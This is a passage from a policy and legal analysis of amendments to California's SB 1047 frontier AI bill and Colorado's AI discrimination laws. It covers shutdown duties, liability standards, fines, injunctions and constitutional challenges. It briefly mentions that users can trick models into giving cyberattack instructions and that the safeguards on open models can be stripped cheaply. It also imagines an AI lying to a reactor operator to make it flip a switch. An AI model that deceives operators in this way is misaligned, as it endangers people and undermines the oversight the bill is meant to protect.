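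These errors had large effects, but the corrections were uncontroversial because the printed text made little sense and a one-word change fixed it. Officials could also compare the German or Dutch version with the others and see which one differed. A state bill in the United States usually has only one authoritative text, so there is no other version to compare it with. The "obvious errors" label also covers much smaller mistakes. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) used it in April 2026 to renumber one of two Dutch paragraphs that were both numbered 11.

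The EU uses a separate check when it rewrites a whole law. A codification combines several acts into one without changing their substance. In a 1994 agreement with the European Parliament and Council, the Commission promised not to make substantive changes in these proposals, and the three institutions' legal services examine each one to confirm this. A recast combines old provisions with new ones. The institutions agreed on rules for recasts in 2001 (Parltrack, *Interinstitutional agreement on a more structured use of the recasting technique*). The Commission has to mark its substantive changes, and the legal services check that there are no others.

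The Assembly privacy committee wrote both the June 2024 amendments to SB 1047 and the explanation of them, which did not discuss the removal of the ban on starting dangerous training runs. SB 1047 had no safeguard like the EU's recast rules, under which lawyers from outside the committee would have had to flag that deletion if the drafters had not marked it as a change.

### Why a bill is harder to judge than a statute

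No court has interpreted a bill, and nobody has had to obey it. In the airline case, judges could look at decades of decisions to learn how others had understood the old wording. The 16 May version of SB 1047, by contrast, was less than three weeks old when Wiener amended it, and each side's reading of it was also an argument in a political campaign.

No court will ever settle what a superseded draft meant. In June, for example, Wiener changed "reasonably exclude the possibility" to "reasonable assurance." Mowshowitz had already understood the old words in the milder sense, and he wrote, "Whether or not my previous interpretation was true before, it definitely applies now." The edit left the standard unchanged if he had read the May text correctly, but lowered it if the bill's critics had.

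Some of the courts' factors are also less useful for bills. In court, ambiguity in the old text suggests that an amendment is a clarification. But opponents can make a bill look ambiguous by publicising an alarming interpretation that few people would otherwise have considered. A prompt amendment is also weak evidence of clarification when every amendment comes within months. However, a bill's author is often a better source on its original meaning than a later legislature is on the meaning of an old statute. The same senator wrote both versions of SB 1047, whereas the Supreme Court of California saw "some incongruity" in a legislature speaking for one that sat decades earlier. But the author is not neutral and may call a concession a clarification to avoid admitting defeat.

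The courts' test can still be adapted to bills by asking these questions:

1. Can anyone describe a concrete case in which the old text gives an absurd result?
2. Did people who wanted a strong bill accept that the old text allowed that result?
3. Would a smaller edit have cured the problem?

Supporters' agreement that an error is real is valuable evidence because they don't want to help the bill's critics. For example, Mowshowitz had himself suggested something similar to the derivative-model repair, which is a good sign for it. If supporters deny that the text has the absurd meaning, they should still lose nothing from an amendment that spells out their own interpretation. The same questions apply to enacted laws such as Colorado's, which has contradictory exemptions.

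### Testing a model before using it

Anthropic (2024) raised one possible error in a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. Under "minor changes", it asked her to remove a "potential catch-22", wording that could be read as "preventing external testing of a model before a model was tested". The likely source was a clause that required developers to assess whether a covered model could cause critical harm before using it.

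Suppose a company has finished training a covered model and hires outside biologists to test whether it can help make a dangerous virus. The biologists need to run the model to do this. If running it counts as using it, the company has to finish the assessment before it can start the tests that the assessment depends on.

The defect was probably real, though small. Supporters can't have wanted its result, because the bill elsewhere required developers to describe their testing in enough detail for third parties to repeat it. The problem may never have arisen in practice, since a judge could have decided that testing a model is not "using" it, or that a developer could make a first assessment without running it. But a cautious company's lawyers might still have delayed outside tests, which would have undermined the bill's purpose.

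The bill the legislature passed in August removed the catch-22 with a few words that exempted use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation. Deleting "using", so that only public or commercial release required an assessment, would also have removed it. But a company could then have run an untested model inside its own business for months, using it to write code or do research. That would have been a mixed amendment, although its supporters could have defended it with the same complaint about the catch-22.

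Anthropic's list of minor changes also had two requests about the definition of critical harm. One was to exclude military and intelligence operations that serve US national security objectives. An absurd result is easy to describe here, because without the exclusion a developer could face liability for a lawful military strike. The other was to delete a "vague catch-all", the clause covering other threats as severe as the listed ones. The letter gave no example of a harm that this clause would wrongly cover. Vagueness is a problem for companies trying to comply, but deleting the clause would have excluded every grave harm that the drafters had not thought of. A smaller edit, such as adding a minimum number of deaths, would have made the clause more precise without excluding them all.

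### Shutting down copies outside a developer's control

SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model. The May text defined this as stopping the model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". It did not specify which person. Read literally, the definition included a copy that a stranger abroad had downloaded to a laptop, which the developer had no way to switch off. On that reading, no developer could lawfully publish a covered model for download.

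Wiener's June amendments replaced "a person" in the definition with the original developer or a person operating a computing cluster. They also excluded any model obtained under a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately, which describes the usual licence for open models.

Mowshowitz rejected the critics' interpretation. He had argued before the amendment that the duty covered only copies a developer controlled, so he considered both edits clarifications. But he also thought the exception for open models defeated the purpose of the shutdown rule, because nobody can recall a published model. He thought this gap had always existed and the amendment made it "impossible to miss". Someone who accepted the critics' interpretation would have to conclude that the amendment removed an impossible duty and, by doing so, allowed developers to release dangerous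 models that nobody could shut down.

It is more helpful here to ask whether a smaller edit would have fixed the problem, because the answer does not depend on who was right about the May text. Replacing "a person" with the developer was enough to deal with the copy on a stranger's laptop, and the licence exclusion appears to go further. Suppose a cloud company runs ten thousand copies of a published model for its customers. The first half of the new definition covers operators like this company, but the exclusion seems to take those copies out again because the customers got the model under an open licence. The argument that shutdown is impossible does not justify excluding them, because the company can switch them off.

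Wiener also limited the duty to report safety incidents to copies of the model that the developer controlled. Mowshowitz treated this as another clarification, but the case for that is weaker. A developer can't shut down a copy on somebody else's computer, but it can report an attack it learns was made with that copy. Limiting the duty to incidents the developer knew about would have removed the impossible requirement while keeping these useful reports. The change is therefore better described as a mixed amendment, unless the May text had already excluded incidents involving copies outside the developer's control.

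### The missing mental state

SB 1047's list of harms included damage that an AI caused autonomously, through conduct that "would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human". But most crimes require a mental state as well as an act. Taking someone's money, for example, is theft only if the taker means to steal it. If an AI emptied thousands of bank accounts, its developer could argue that a human who did the same thing without any intent would have committed no crime, so the clause did not apply, a reading that would have made the clause nearly useless.

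In June, Wiener changed "a human" to "a human with the necessary mental state". The new wording broadens the clause, because a court must assume the intent instead of requiring someone to prove it. The added words could be mistaken for an extra condition, which would normally narrow the clause. Mowshowitz called the edit "a technical fix to ensure nothing stupid happens".

A reader who commented on his article worried that the bill would become much broader if courts assumed the guilty mind, because almost any act is a crime when done with a bad enough motive. Telling someone how a lock works is usually legal, for example, but it can be a crime if the speaker wants to help a burglar. An ordinary answer from a chatbot could therefore become criminal conduct. The reader considered whether the word "autonomously" would prevent this, since a chatbot that only informs people might not be acting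 autonomously. But if the word excluded everything that depends on a human's later decision, it would also exclude an AI that lied about the state of a nuclear reactor to get an operator to flip a switch.

The reader was right that the edit widened the clause, but other parts of the bill limited the effect. The damage had to reach $500 million, and the model had to make the harm significantly easier to cause. A chatbot that repeated a textbook's description of locks would meet neither condition. The edit could plausibly add cases where a model gives an attacker rare technical help with shutting down a power grid, which is close to what the bill was written to prevent.

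Mowshowitz's agreement is weaker evidence here than it was for the derivative-model repair, because this edit made the bill stricter, which is what he wanted. When an amendment tightens a bill, opponents' agreement that the old text was defective is more informative. The commenter did not dispute the gap in the old wording, but did not endorse the repair either. Wiener could have made a narrower repair by assuming the mental state only for listed crimes, such as theft, arson and assault. That would have covered the emptied bank accounts without making every helpful answer a potential crime.

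The same edit also required the AI's conduct to cause bodily harm, theft or harm to property. Mowshowitz doubted that this would matter except in unusual cases, where he thought its effect could go either way. One such case is an AI that illegally blocks access to a payment company's computers for a week. Businesses might lose $600 million in sales even though nobody was hurt and the AI stole and broke nothing. The May text probably covered that, once a court had dealt with the question of intent, but the June text may not have. The drafters could have corrected the mental state without adding this harm requirement, so it is best judged as a separate amendment.

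## Judging changes to liability and enforcement

In August 2024, Wiener amended SB 1047 again. Most of the changes concerned whom the state could punish, for what, and when. The usual argument for such changes is that the old text was overbroad, meaning that it made people answer for things that were not their fault. Two questions test this argument:

1. Did the old text make someone answer for harm that they could not foresee, prevent or control?
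2. Does the amendment release only those people?

An amendment is a fix if the old text caught blameless people and the amendment releases only them. If it also releases others, it is mixed. If the old text caught nobody unfairly, the amendment weakens the bill, unless it cures some other defect such as a vague standard.

Applying the test requires some knowledge of liability law. Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, a person who fails to take reasonable care must pay for the injuries this causes. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that California's Civil Code already contained this rule. Under strict liability, which American courts apply to activities such as blasting with explosives, a person must pay no matter how careful they were. Both rules also require causation, a close enough link between the person's conduct and the harm.

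Suppose a terrorist uses a company's AI model to plan an attack. Under strict liability, the company would pay even if it had run every known safety test. Under negligence, it would pay only if a reasonable developer would have done more. It would pay nothing under either rule if the model had only corrected the terrorist's spelling.

People disagreed about how much control a developer has over misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the privacy committee's June analysis, wanted liability to rest with the user who meant to do harm, not with a developer who "could not foresee, let alone block" every use. Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047 since its release, asked readers of *SB 1047 is Amended* to imagine a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. Anthropic rejected a similar comparison in its July letter, arguing that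 a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop, but a developer can in principle train an AI system to refuse.

That control is weaker for models that anyone can download. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) noted that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer can't prevent this after releasing a model, but it can foresee it when deciding whether to release.

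Overbreadth can justify narrowing a developer's liability for what other people do with its model. But a company always controls whether it writes a safety framework, hires an auditor or reports an incident, so overbreadth cannot justify dropping a fine for failing to write the framework.

### The August amendments in one table

The table compares the bill as it stood before August with California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version both chambers passed at the end of that month. It covers the liability and enforcement changes described in Calvin's overview. "Stricter" marks a change that added a duty or widened a power.

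| Subject | Before August | Final bill | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks | Reasonable care to prevent them | Mixed: courts know the new standard well, but it is probably lower |
| Link to the harm | The model "caused or enabled" it | The model "caused or materially enabled" it | Fix: releases developers whose model gave only trivial help |
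| Fine-tuning another company's model | Duties start at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure that a state body could change from 2027 | The fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million, a figure no agency can change | Fix, unless a court reads one badly drafted clause literally |
| False certification | Penalty of perjury | Existing law on false documents sent to public agencies | Small loss: honest mistakes were never perjury |
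| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a board of nine | Loss: no official has to review developers' statements |
| Fines on developers | For violations in general | Only if the violation causes harm or is an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Mixed, with a large loss: obvious violations escape too |
| Court orders | Only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat | For any violation, under California's general rules | Stricter, though the bill no longer mentions shutdown or deletion |
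| Safety frameworks | Developers file them with the Division | Developers publish them, with redactions | Stricter: outsiders can check them |
| Rules for auditors | Optional guidance | Binding regulations | Stricter: auditors must meet a common standard |
| Dishonest auditors | No specific penalty | Fines for knowing misrepresentation | Stricter, but the fines are small |

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

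The bill stated that "reasonable assurance" "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", as Brookings pointed out. Opponents still often described it as a demand for proof, and researchers at Caltech called the degree of confidence it required virtually impossible. The old standard did not hold developers responsible for harm nobody could have foreseen, so the overbreadth argument fails here.

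Another defect of "reasonable assurance" was that it had much less case law behind it than "reasonable care", which courts have applied to all sorts of accidents for centuries. Brookings expected the change to reasonable care to bring "likely less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment".

To see what might be lost, suppose a developer tests whether its model can help make a nerve agent. It runs every test its competitors run, and the results are inconclusive. The developer can hardly claim reasonable assurance that the model is safe, but it may well have taken reasonable care, because no other company does more. A court can find a whole industry careless, but it rarely starts from that assumption.

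The two versions differed less on releasing the model. Both prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, whatever steps the developer had taken.

The amendment also listed four factors for courts to consider in judging reasonable care: the quality of the developer's safety framework, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' frameworks, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors made the standard more predictable. Wiener could have attached them to "reasonable assurance" instead, which would have removed much of the vagueness without lowering the standard. The change is therefore a mixed amendment, though it lowered the standard only modestly.

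### Near-strict liability or a restatement of existing law

Ball thought the amended bill was still far too harsh. He feared it would amount "in essence" to strict liability for frontier developers, especially those that publish their models. He had hoped a company with a good safety framework would be largely protected, but the final bill made the framework only one of several factors. Anthropic's July letter leaves some doubt about which approach the company wanted. The outline tied liability to a framework that fell short of best practice, but in the detailed list Anthropic asked only for the framework's quality to be "a factor".

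Ball's example was a model giving precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which the bill's definition of critical harm mentions. Users can trick nearly any model into doing this. But a critical harm also required the attack to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Most successful tricks of this kind would therefore not have led to a penalty for the developer.

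His worry is more convincing in the rare case where a catastrophe does happen. A jury would judge the developer's precautions knowing the outcome, and any test the developer had skipped might look like an obvious omission. But juries in ordinary negligence cases have the same bias, and the August amendments did not create it.

Ball could have made a better argument by citing the ban on releasing dangerous models. The ban applied "if there is an unreasonable risk", with no requirement that the developer knew of the risk or could have found it. Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly and misses a dangerous ability that no existing test could detect. Read literally, the ban might still have applied, which would be close to strict liability. A court could have avoided this result by judging the risk on what the company could have known at the time. Writing that standard into the bill would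 have been a clear fix, but the August amendments did not include it.

Brookings took nearly the opposite view from Ball's, arguing that developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, so the bill largely clarified what that meant for advanced AI. This is a good defence of the reasonable care standard, but the bill would have changed more than Brookings suggests. It would have given the attorney general clear authority to sue, as Mowshowitz noted in *Guide to SB 1047*, and Anthropic thought it would help establish that developers can share responsibility for foreseeable misuse.

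Both arguments concern the standard of care and the link between model and harm. Neither shows that the state should have to wait for harm before it can fine a company. Ball's complaint that the duty was too vague does not apply to a missing audit. Brookings' argument strengthens the case against cutting those fines, because if ordinary negligence law already made developers pay for careless harm, then penalties for unsafe practice before harm were among the most important things SB 1047 added.

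### Trivial help and cheap fine-tuning

The change from "enabled" to "materially enabled" easily passes the overbreadth test. If foreign hackers used a model to translate their emails while planning an attack that did $600 million of damage to a power grid, the model would, in a loose sense, have enabled the attack. Its developer could have prevented this only by making the model refuse to translate ordinary emails. Under the new wording, translating the emails would not count as enabling the attack, but finding the flaw that let the hackers into the grid still would.

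Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous but could have built a dangerous model just as easily from scratch. Ordinary tort law would not treat the original developer as the cause of the resulting harm, and he said the amendment confirmed this. Mowshowitz agreed that courts would probably have reached the same result under the old wording, in which case the bill's supporters gave up nothing.

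The drafters did not repeat the phrase in the clause on fines, which covered a violation that "causes" death, injury or damage. A developer could have argued that the terrorist caused the deaths and the model only enabled them. Mowshowitz read the fines as covering both situations, and a court might have agreed, since the law sometimes treats a careless person as a cause of a foreseeable crime. But the mismatch gave developers an argument the definition of critical harm had been written to rule out.

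The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning protected smaller companies, but it would have made no immediate difference, because reaching the existing threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations already cost about $21 million at Clark's 2024 price. The minimum would have mattered if prices had more than halved or the state had lowered the threshold below about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

Someone who spends $1 million turning a model into a weapons expert can foresee the danger, so the spending minimum exempted some people who were not blameless. It is still reasonable to call it a fix, because Wiener wanted to regulate well-resourced developers and the original developer was supposed to remain responsible for cheaper modifications. Anthropic had asked for a larger exemption, covering anyone who spent less than $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model as expensive as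 Grok 4, the cutoff would have been about $49 million.

Under a related amendment, when several companies fine-tuned the same model in turn, each took on duties only once it reached the full threshold by itself. Calvin expected courts to deal with companies that deliberately split the work to stay under the threshold.

The drafters also seem to have put the $10 million threshold in the wrong place. Under the final bill, a fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this excludes any fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less. If somebody spent $2.50 stripping out a model's safeguards, the result would be neither a covered model nor a derivative, so the original developer's duties towards derivatives would not apply to it.

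Mowshowitz assumed the opposite, that the original developer would answer for any fine-tuning below $10 million. A court could have agreed with him by reading the cost as part of the description of the threshold, not as a condition that each copy had to meet. Developers would also still have had to assess the risk of people removing safeguards in their safety frameworks, so the literal reading would not have ended their responsibility entirely. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide. Even so, an amendment meant to protect people who fine-tune models may have released the companies that made those models.

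### Perjury, the regulator and the auditors

Before August, developers had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. California convicts people of perjury only if they wilfully state something they know is false, so a developer who made an honest but wrong prediction about a model would have committed no crime. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, nevertheless promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse".

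The alleged defect was therefore not real, although some people feared that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision. Removing the provision eliminated a criminal penalty for deliberate lies about catastrophic risks. Brookings thought this might make little difference because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and seldom win. The final bill still required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign the company's statement, and existing law on false documents still applied.

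Abolishing the Frontier Model Division probably weakened the bill more. Anthropic had objected that the Division would have a broad, vague mandate and no experience building advanced models. Calvin said that the amendment addressed worries about "excessive institutional overhead". The existing Government Operations Agency took over three of the Division's responsibilities: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. The board overseeing this work grew from five members to nine and gained experts on weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and AI safety.

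Ball complained that the Division still existed "in all but name". He was right about its power to write rules and guidance, but according to the privacy committee, the June text also required the Division to review developers' certifications every year and advise the attorney general on possible violations. The final bill sent developers' statements straight to the attorney general and required nobody to review them. So the amendment kept most of the rule-making that critics had feared and dropped the routine checking, which seems less objectionable. A narrower amendment could have kept the checking and cut most of the rule-making.

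The June text also provided for model jury instructions, which might have made verdicts more predictable. The final bill omitted them, which can't have eased Ball's concern about unpredictable courts.

Other amendments let outsiders do some of the checking by requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks and audit reports, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The attorney general could demand the full versions. Publication would have let researchers and competitors notice a weak framework and helped courts compare one developer's precautions with another's. However, developers got 30 days to submit changes instead of ten business days.

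Ball objected that the unredacted documents might contain classified information from tests done with the federal government. This is a reasonable concern about the attorney general's access to the documents, but not about their publication. The bill did not apply where federal law overrode it, though an explicit exception for classified material would have been clearer.

The final bill required yearly audits from 2026 and binding rules for auditors from 2027. Anthropic (2024) criticized this combination in a letter to Newsom on 21 August, warning that auditors would have to judge whether developers had taken "reasonable care", under rules written by a state agency, before any harm had happened. However, developers did not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations, so the audits would mainly have produced information and put pressure on developers rather than forcing them to make changes.

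The penalties for dishonest auditors were weak and carelessly drafted. Penalties for related violations could total at most $10 million, and the usual amounts were $50,000 or $100,000. Mowshowitz worried that some of those involved might plan to pay them, given that the models cost over $100 million. The clause also cited paragraph 6, on publishing audit reports, when the ban on misrepresentation was in paragraph 7. The mistake might not have mattered, because the same clause separately penalised auditors who intentionally broke the other paragraphs.

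### Fines before anyone is hurt

The most important August amendment limited when the state could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. The final bill allowed such a fine only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

Anthropic had argued for a change of this kind in July, on the grounds that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe. As evidence, it said that its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months writing its safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It warned that a state agency with less experience might require the wrong tests, and that companies would then spend their time on those instead of looking for better ones.

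Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence. Each company would choose and publish its own precautions. If a company's poor precautions contributed to a catastrophe, it would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Developers understand their models better than officials do, so the threat of liability would push the best-informed people to prevent a disaster. Anthropic also thought this would appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore a risk they did not believe in and bear the consequences if they were wrong.

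A company may not be able to pay for all the damage it causes. A developer worth $5 billion can cover $1 billion of damage, but if it causes $400 billion, it can pay at most $5 billion, or 1.25%. Victims or taxpayers bear the rest. Punitive damages would not help, because the company would have nothing left to pay them with.

This affects what the company does beforehand. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and reduces the chance of the $400 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand. On average, it prevents $400 million of damage, so it is well worth the cost. But the company can lose at most $5 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $5 million on average. A company that cared only about money would not buy it.

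Fines imposed before harm occurs can reduce this problem because they are small enough for the company to pay. If the company were sure to be fined $10 million for omitting the safeguard, it would have reason to spend up to $15 million on it. The safeguard costs $50 million, so SB 1047's original fines would have only partly closed the gap. They would have worked better for cheaper precautions, such as outside testing or writing a proper framework.

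The severity of the problem depends on the developer's size. A company worth $200 billion could in principle pay half of the $400 billion, although its value is not cash and would probably collapse after such a disaster. The problem is worst for a small company with a dangerous model, which has the least to lose.

How well liability works also depends on which disasters come first. If several $1 billion accidents happened years before anything larger, developers would have a strong reason to prevent them, and many of the same precautions would help against larger ones. If AI improves so fast that the first serious accident is enormous, liability would come too late. Compulsory insurance might help in both cases, because insurers would charge careless developers more before anything went wrong. But insurers would have to price the risk accurately and be able to pay claims. Anthropic mentioned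 insurance regulation as one possible mechanism in its August letter, but SB 1047 did not require developers to carry insurance.

Anthropic's own forecasts are a problem for its argument about timing, because they imply that the danger could arrive before the rules. In its August letter, the company said that serious misuse could be possible in as little as one to three years, and that detailed rules might become appropriate in perhaps two to three.

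### What an injunction could still do

Under the final text, the attorney general could sue over any violation and could still ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The condition about harm applied only to the fine, and an injury to one person or damage to property was enough to meet it. Brookings therefore overstated the change when it wrote that the state could now sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened.

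The August amendments even removed a limit on injunctions. According to the privacy committee's summary, the June text let courts grant them only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat. The amendments replaced this limit with California's general rules. Calvin described the bar under those rules as "high but reachable", because the state would have to show a threat of irreparable injury. Anthropic complained that the attorney general kept broad power to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred.

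An injunction can be more powerful than a fine in an emergency. If a company were about to release a model that could help make a pandemic virus, a court could stop the release even if the company was willing to pay any fine. The final bill no longer mentioned full shutdown or deletion of a model, but courts could still grant "any other relief" they thought appropriate.

Injunctions are much weaker at getting companies to obey the law before they are caught. Suppose a developer never writes a safety framework. If the attorney general finds out, a court may order the company to write one, and the company may also have to pay the state's legal costs, but it faces no fine for the months without one. A company that expects this has little reason to comply until it gets caught, and with the Division abolished, its staff would not be there to check.

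Anthropic's proposal would have dealt with this case better. Its letter would still have let the state act against a company before any harm occurred if the company failed to publish or follow a safety framework, lied about one, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. The next table shows what the state could have done in four cases where nobody had yet been harmed.

| Case | Before August | Anthropic's July proposal | Final bill |
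|---|---|---|---|
| A developer never writes a safety framework | Fine | Penalty | Injunction, no fine |
| A developer publishes a framework and ignores it | Fine | Penalty | Injunction, no fine |
| A developer follows its framework, but the state thinks the tests are inadequate | Fine | Nothing | Injunction, no fine |
| A model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Fine and injunction | Penalty or injunction | Fine and injunction |

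The column on Anthropic's proposal assumes that the company meant "enforcement" to include penalties. The column on the final bill assumes that ignoring a framework is not in itself a threat to public safety. An attorney general could have argued that ignoring one is such a threat, because the word "imminent" may apply only to "risk", not to "threat". That reading would have restored fines for some serious violations, but a company would have fought it in court.

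Anthropic's argument about scientific uncertainty applies to inadequate tests. Experts may disagree in good faith about which tests are good enough, and a company that chose its tests sensibly could have been fined $10 million because an official preferred different ones. The argument does not apply to a company that has no framework or ignores its own, because no further research is needed to know that it broke the law.

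The amendment is therefore mixed, because it fixed a plausible defect but removed more than the fix required. The excess was also a concession. Calvin wrote that the change was a response to "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement", and Mowshowitz, who still supported the bill, called it "a big compromise" and found it "rather scary" that serious fines would apply only after large harms. A narrower amendment could have exempted good-faith disagreements about testing and kept the fines for companies that skipped the framework, the audit or the incident report.

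## Judging changes made to avoid constitutional challenges

Legislators also cut provisions because they expect a court to strike them down. This can be a good reason, but anyone who dislikes a duty can call it unconstitutional, and most disputed provisions are removed before a judge considers them. The objection is more credible if courts have accepted a similar one to a similar law. Even then, the defect justifies only the smallest edit that would fix it.

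Colorado is the best place to test this because a constitutional lawsuit and a rewrite of the law were both under way there in spring 2026. SB 24-205 required developers and "deployers", the businesses that use AI to make decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". That term means unlawful differences in how AI systems treat or affect people according to race, sex, age, disability and similar traits. On 9 April 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block the law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) raised the first four objections in this table. The fifth is common in debates about state AI laws but was not among xAI's claims.

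| Objection | What a court would ask | Narrowest cure |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled speech | Does the law make a company express opinions, or only state facts about its product? | Require facts instead of opinions |
| Vagueness | Can an ordinary reader tell what the law requires, and are there limits on officials' discretion? | Define the unclear term |
| Interstate commerce | Does the law favour local businesses, control deals made wholly elsewhere, or burden trade far more than it helps residents? | Limit the law to decisions connected with the state |
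| Equal protection | Does the law make anyone treat people differently by race, without a compelling reason? | Delete the preference and rule out adjustments by race |
| Conflict with federal law | Does a federal statute or valid regulation displace the state law, or make it impossible to obey both? | Make an exception for the actual conflict |

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI relied partly on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a September 2024 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. California had required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, misinformation and other disputed categories. The court ruled that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made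 companies take positions on controversial questions.

The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal. It also described a milder alternative, in which a company could disclose whether it moderated a category of speech without having to define that category in public. California settled the case in 2025 by agreeing not to enforce the disputed reporting requirements. Other parts of the law, such as the duty to post terms of service, remained.

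Courts are more lenient when a law requires a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own product or service. This test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. xAI argued that the test applies only to misleading advertising. That is open to dispute, because xAI's own examples of purely factual disclosures included a ruling on country-of-origin labels for meat, which applied the lenient test to a law that was not aimed at deception.

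xAI has also challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as also seeing "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI appealed, and the case was before the Ninth Circuit on 22 July, when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief in favour of greater transparency (Knight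 Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). The March ruling left California free to enforce the law during the case, but it did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

In a frontier AI bill, a duty to publish the amount of computing power used in training resembles the duties in AB 2013, while a duty to explain what counts as extremism resembles the one in *X Corp.* Safety frameworks fall in between because they combine facts about a company's procedures with judgments about risk. Legislators who feared a challenge could amend the bill to require the company to publish its procedures and test results but not its opinions. *X Corp.* would not justify deleting the whole framework requirement. Nor would it justify dropping a duty to run a safety test, because the case concerned what companies had to report.

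xAI also made a bolder argument in Colorado. It said that designing and training its model, Grok, is itself a form of expression, like designing a video game, so a duty to prevent discriminatory results would force it to change its message. If courts accepted this in full, a developer could raise the same objection to a rule that its model must refuse to help build a bioweapon. Strict scrutiny does not doom every law, and preventing mass deaths is an easier goal to defend than most, but the state would have to justify each such rule.

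Colorado could have met this objection more narrowly by limiting the duty of care to tools sold for making decisions, such as software that scores job applicants, without covering a general chatbot's answers. The replacement law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), draws a similar line. It excludes conversational systems if they are not marketed or intended for important decisions about people and their terms of use prohibit such decisions. xAI says its consumer terms prohibit high-stakes automated decisions but its business terms do not expressly do so, so the consumer version of Grok would probably fall outside the new law, while some business uses could remain covered. But the legislature also removed the duty of care, even for tools designed to make these decisions.

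### Vagueness

Under the Due Process Clause, a law must give people of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it forbids. It must also limit officials' discretion enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply these rules more strictly when a law affects speech.

Some of xAI's examples were convincing. SB 24-205 covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, but it defined that phrase to include any use of AI to generate "any content" about a person that served as a basis for the decision. xAI imagined judges using AI to make a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' law schools, graduation years and grades. The law might have covered this use, even though the AI would only have arranged facts.

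Other examples were weaker. xAI complained that the law did not define "reasonable care", but if that phrase were too vague for an AI law, much of negligence law would be too vague as well.

SB 26-189 replaced the "substantial factor" test with a test of whether the AI "materially influences" a decision. The output has to be more than a trivial factor and has to affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The Colorado General Assembly also excluded clerical uses and tools that only organise information for a person to review. The change is a fix because it exempts the clerkship spreadsheet but still covers software that ranks the applicants.

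The new phrase still needs interpretation. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the attorney general should narrow the proposed presumption about material influence. The legislature can leave such interpretation to rules and examples without deleting a duty. xAI had treated the attorney general's rule-making power as part of the vagueness problem, but clear rules adopted before enforcement would give companies the notice they said they lacked.

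### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states have limited power to restrict that trade. In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Under that ruling, a state law is not automatically invalid because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. But the court distinguished such a law from one that directly regulates out-of-state deals between people with no connection to the state.

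xAI said that SB 24-205 was a law of the second kind because it protected any "Colorado resident", wherever that person happened to be. In its example, a Colorado resident visits a healthcare company's office in another state, and the company uses Grok to make a medical decision there. The example identifies a plausible defect, though xAI's own connection to Colorado is stronger than it suggests, since the company has customers and many registered users there.

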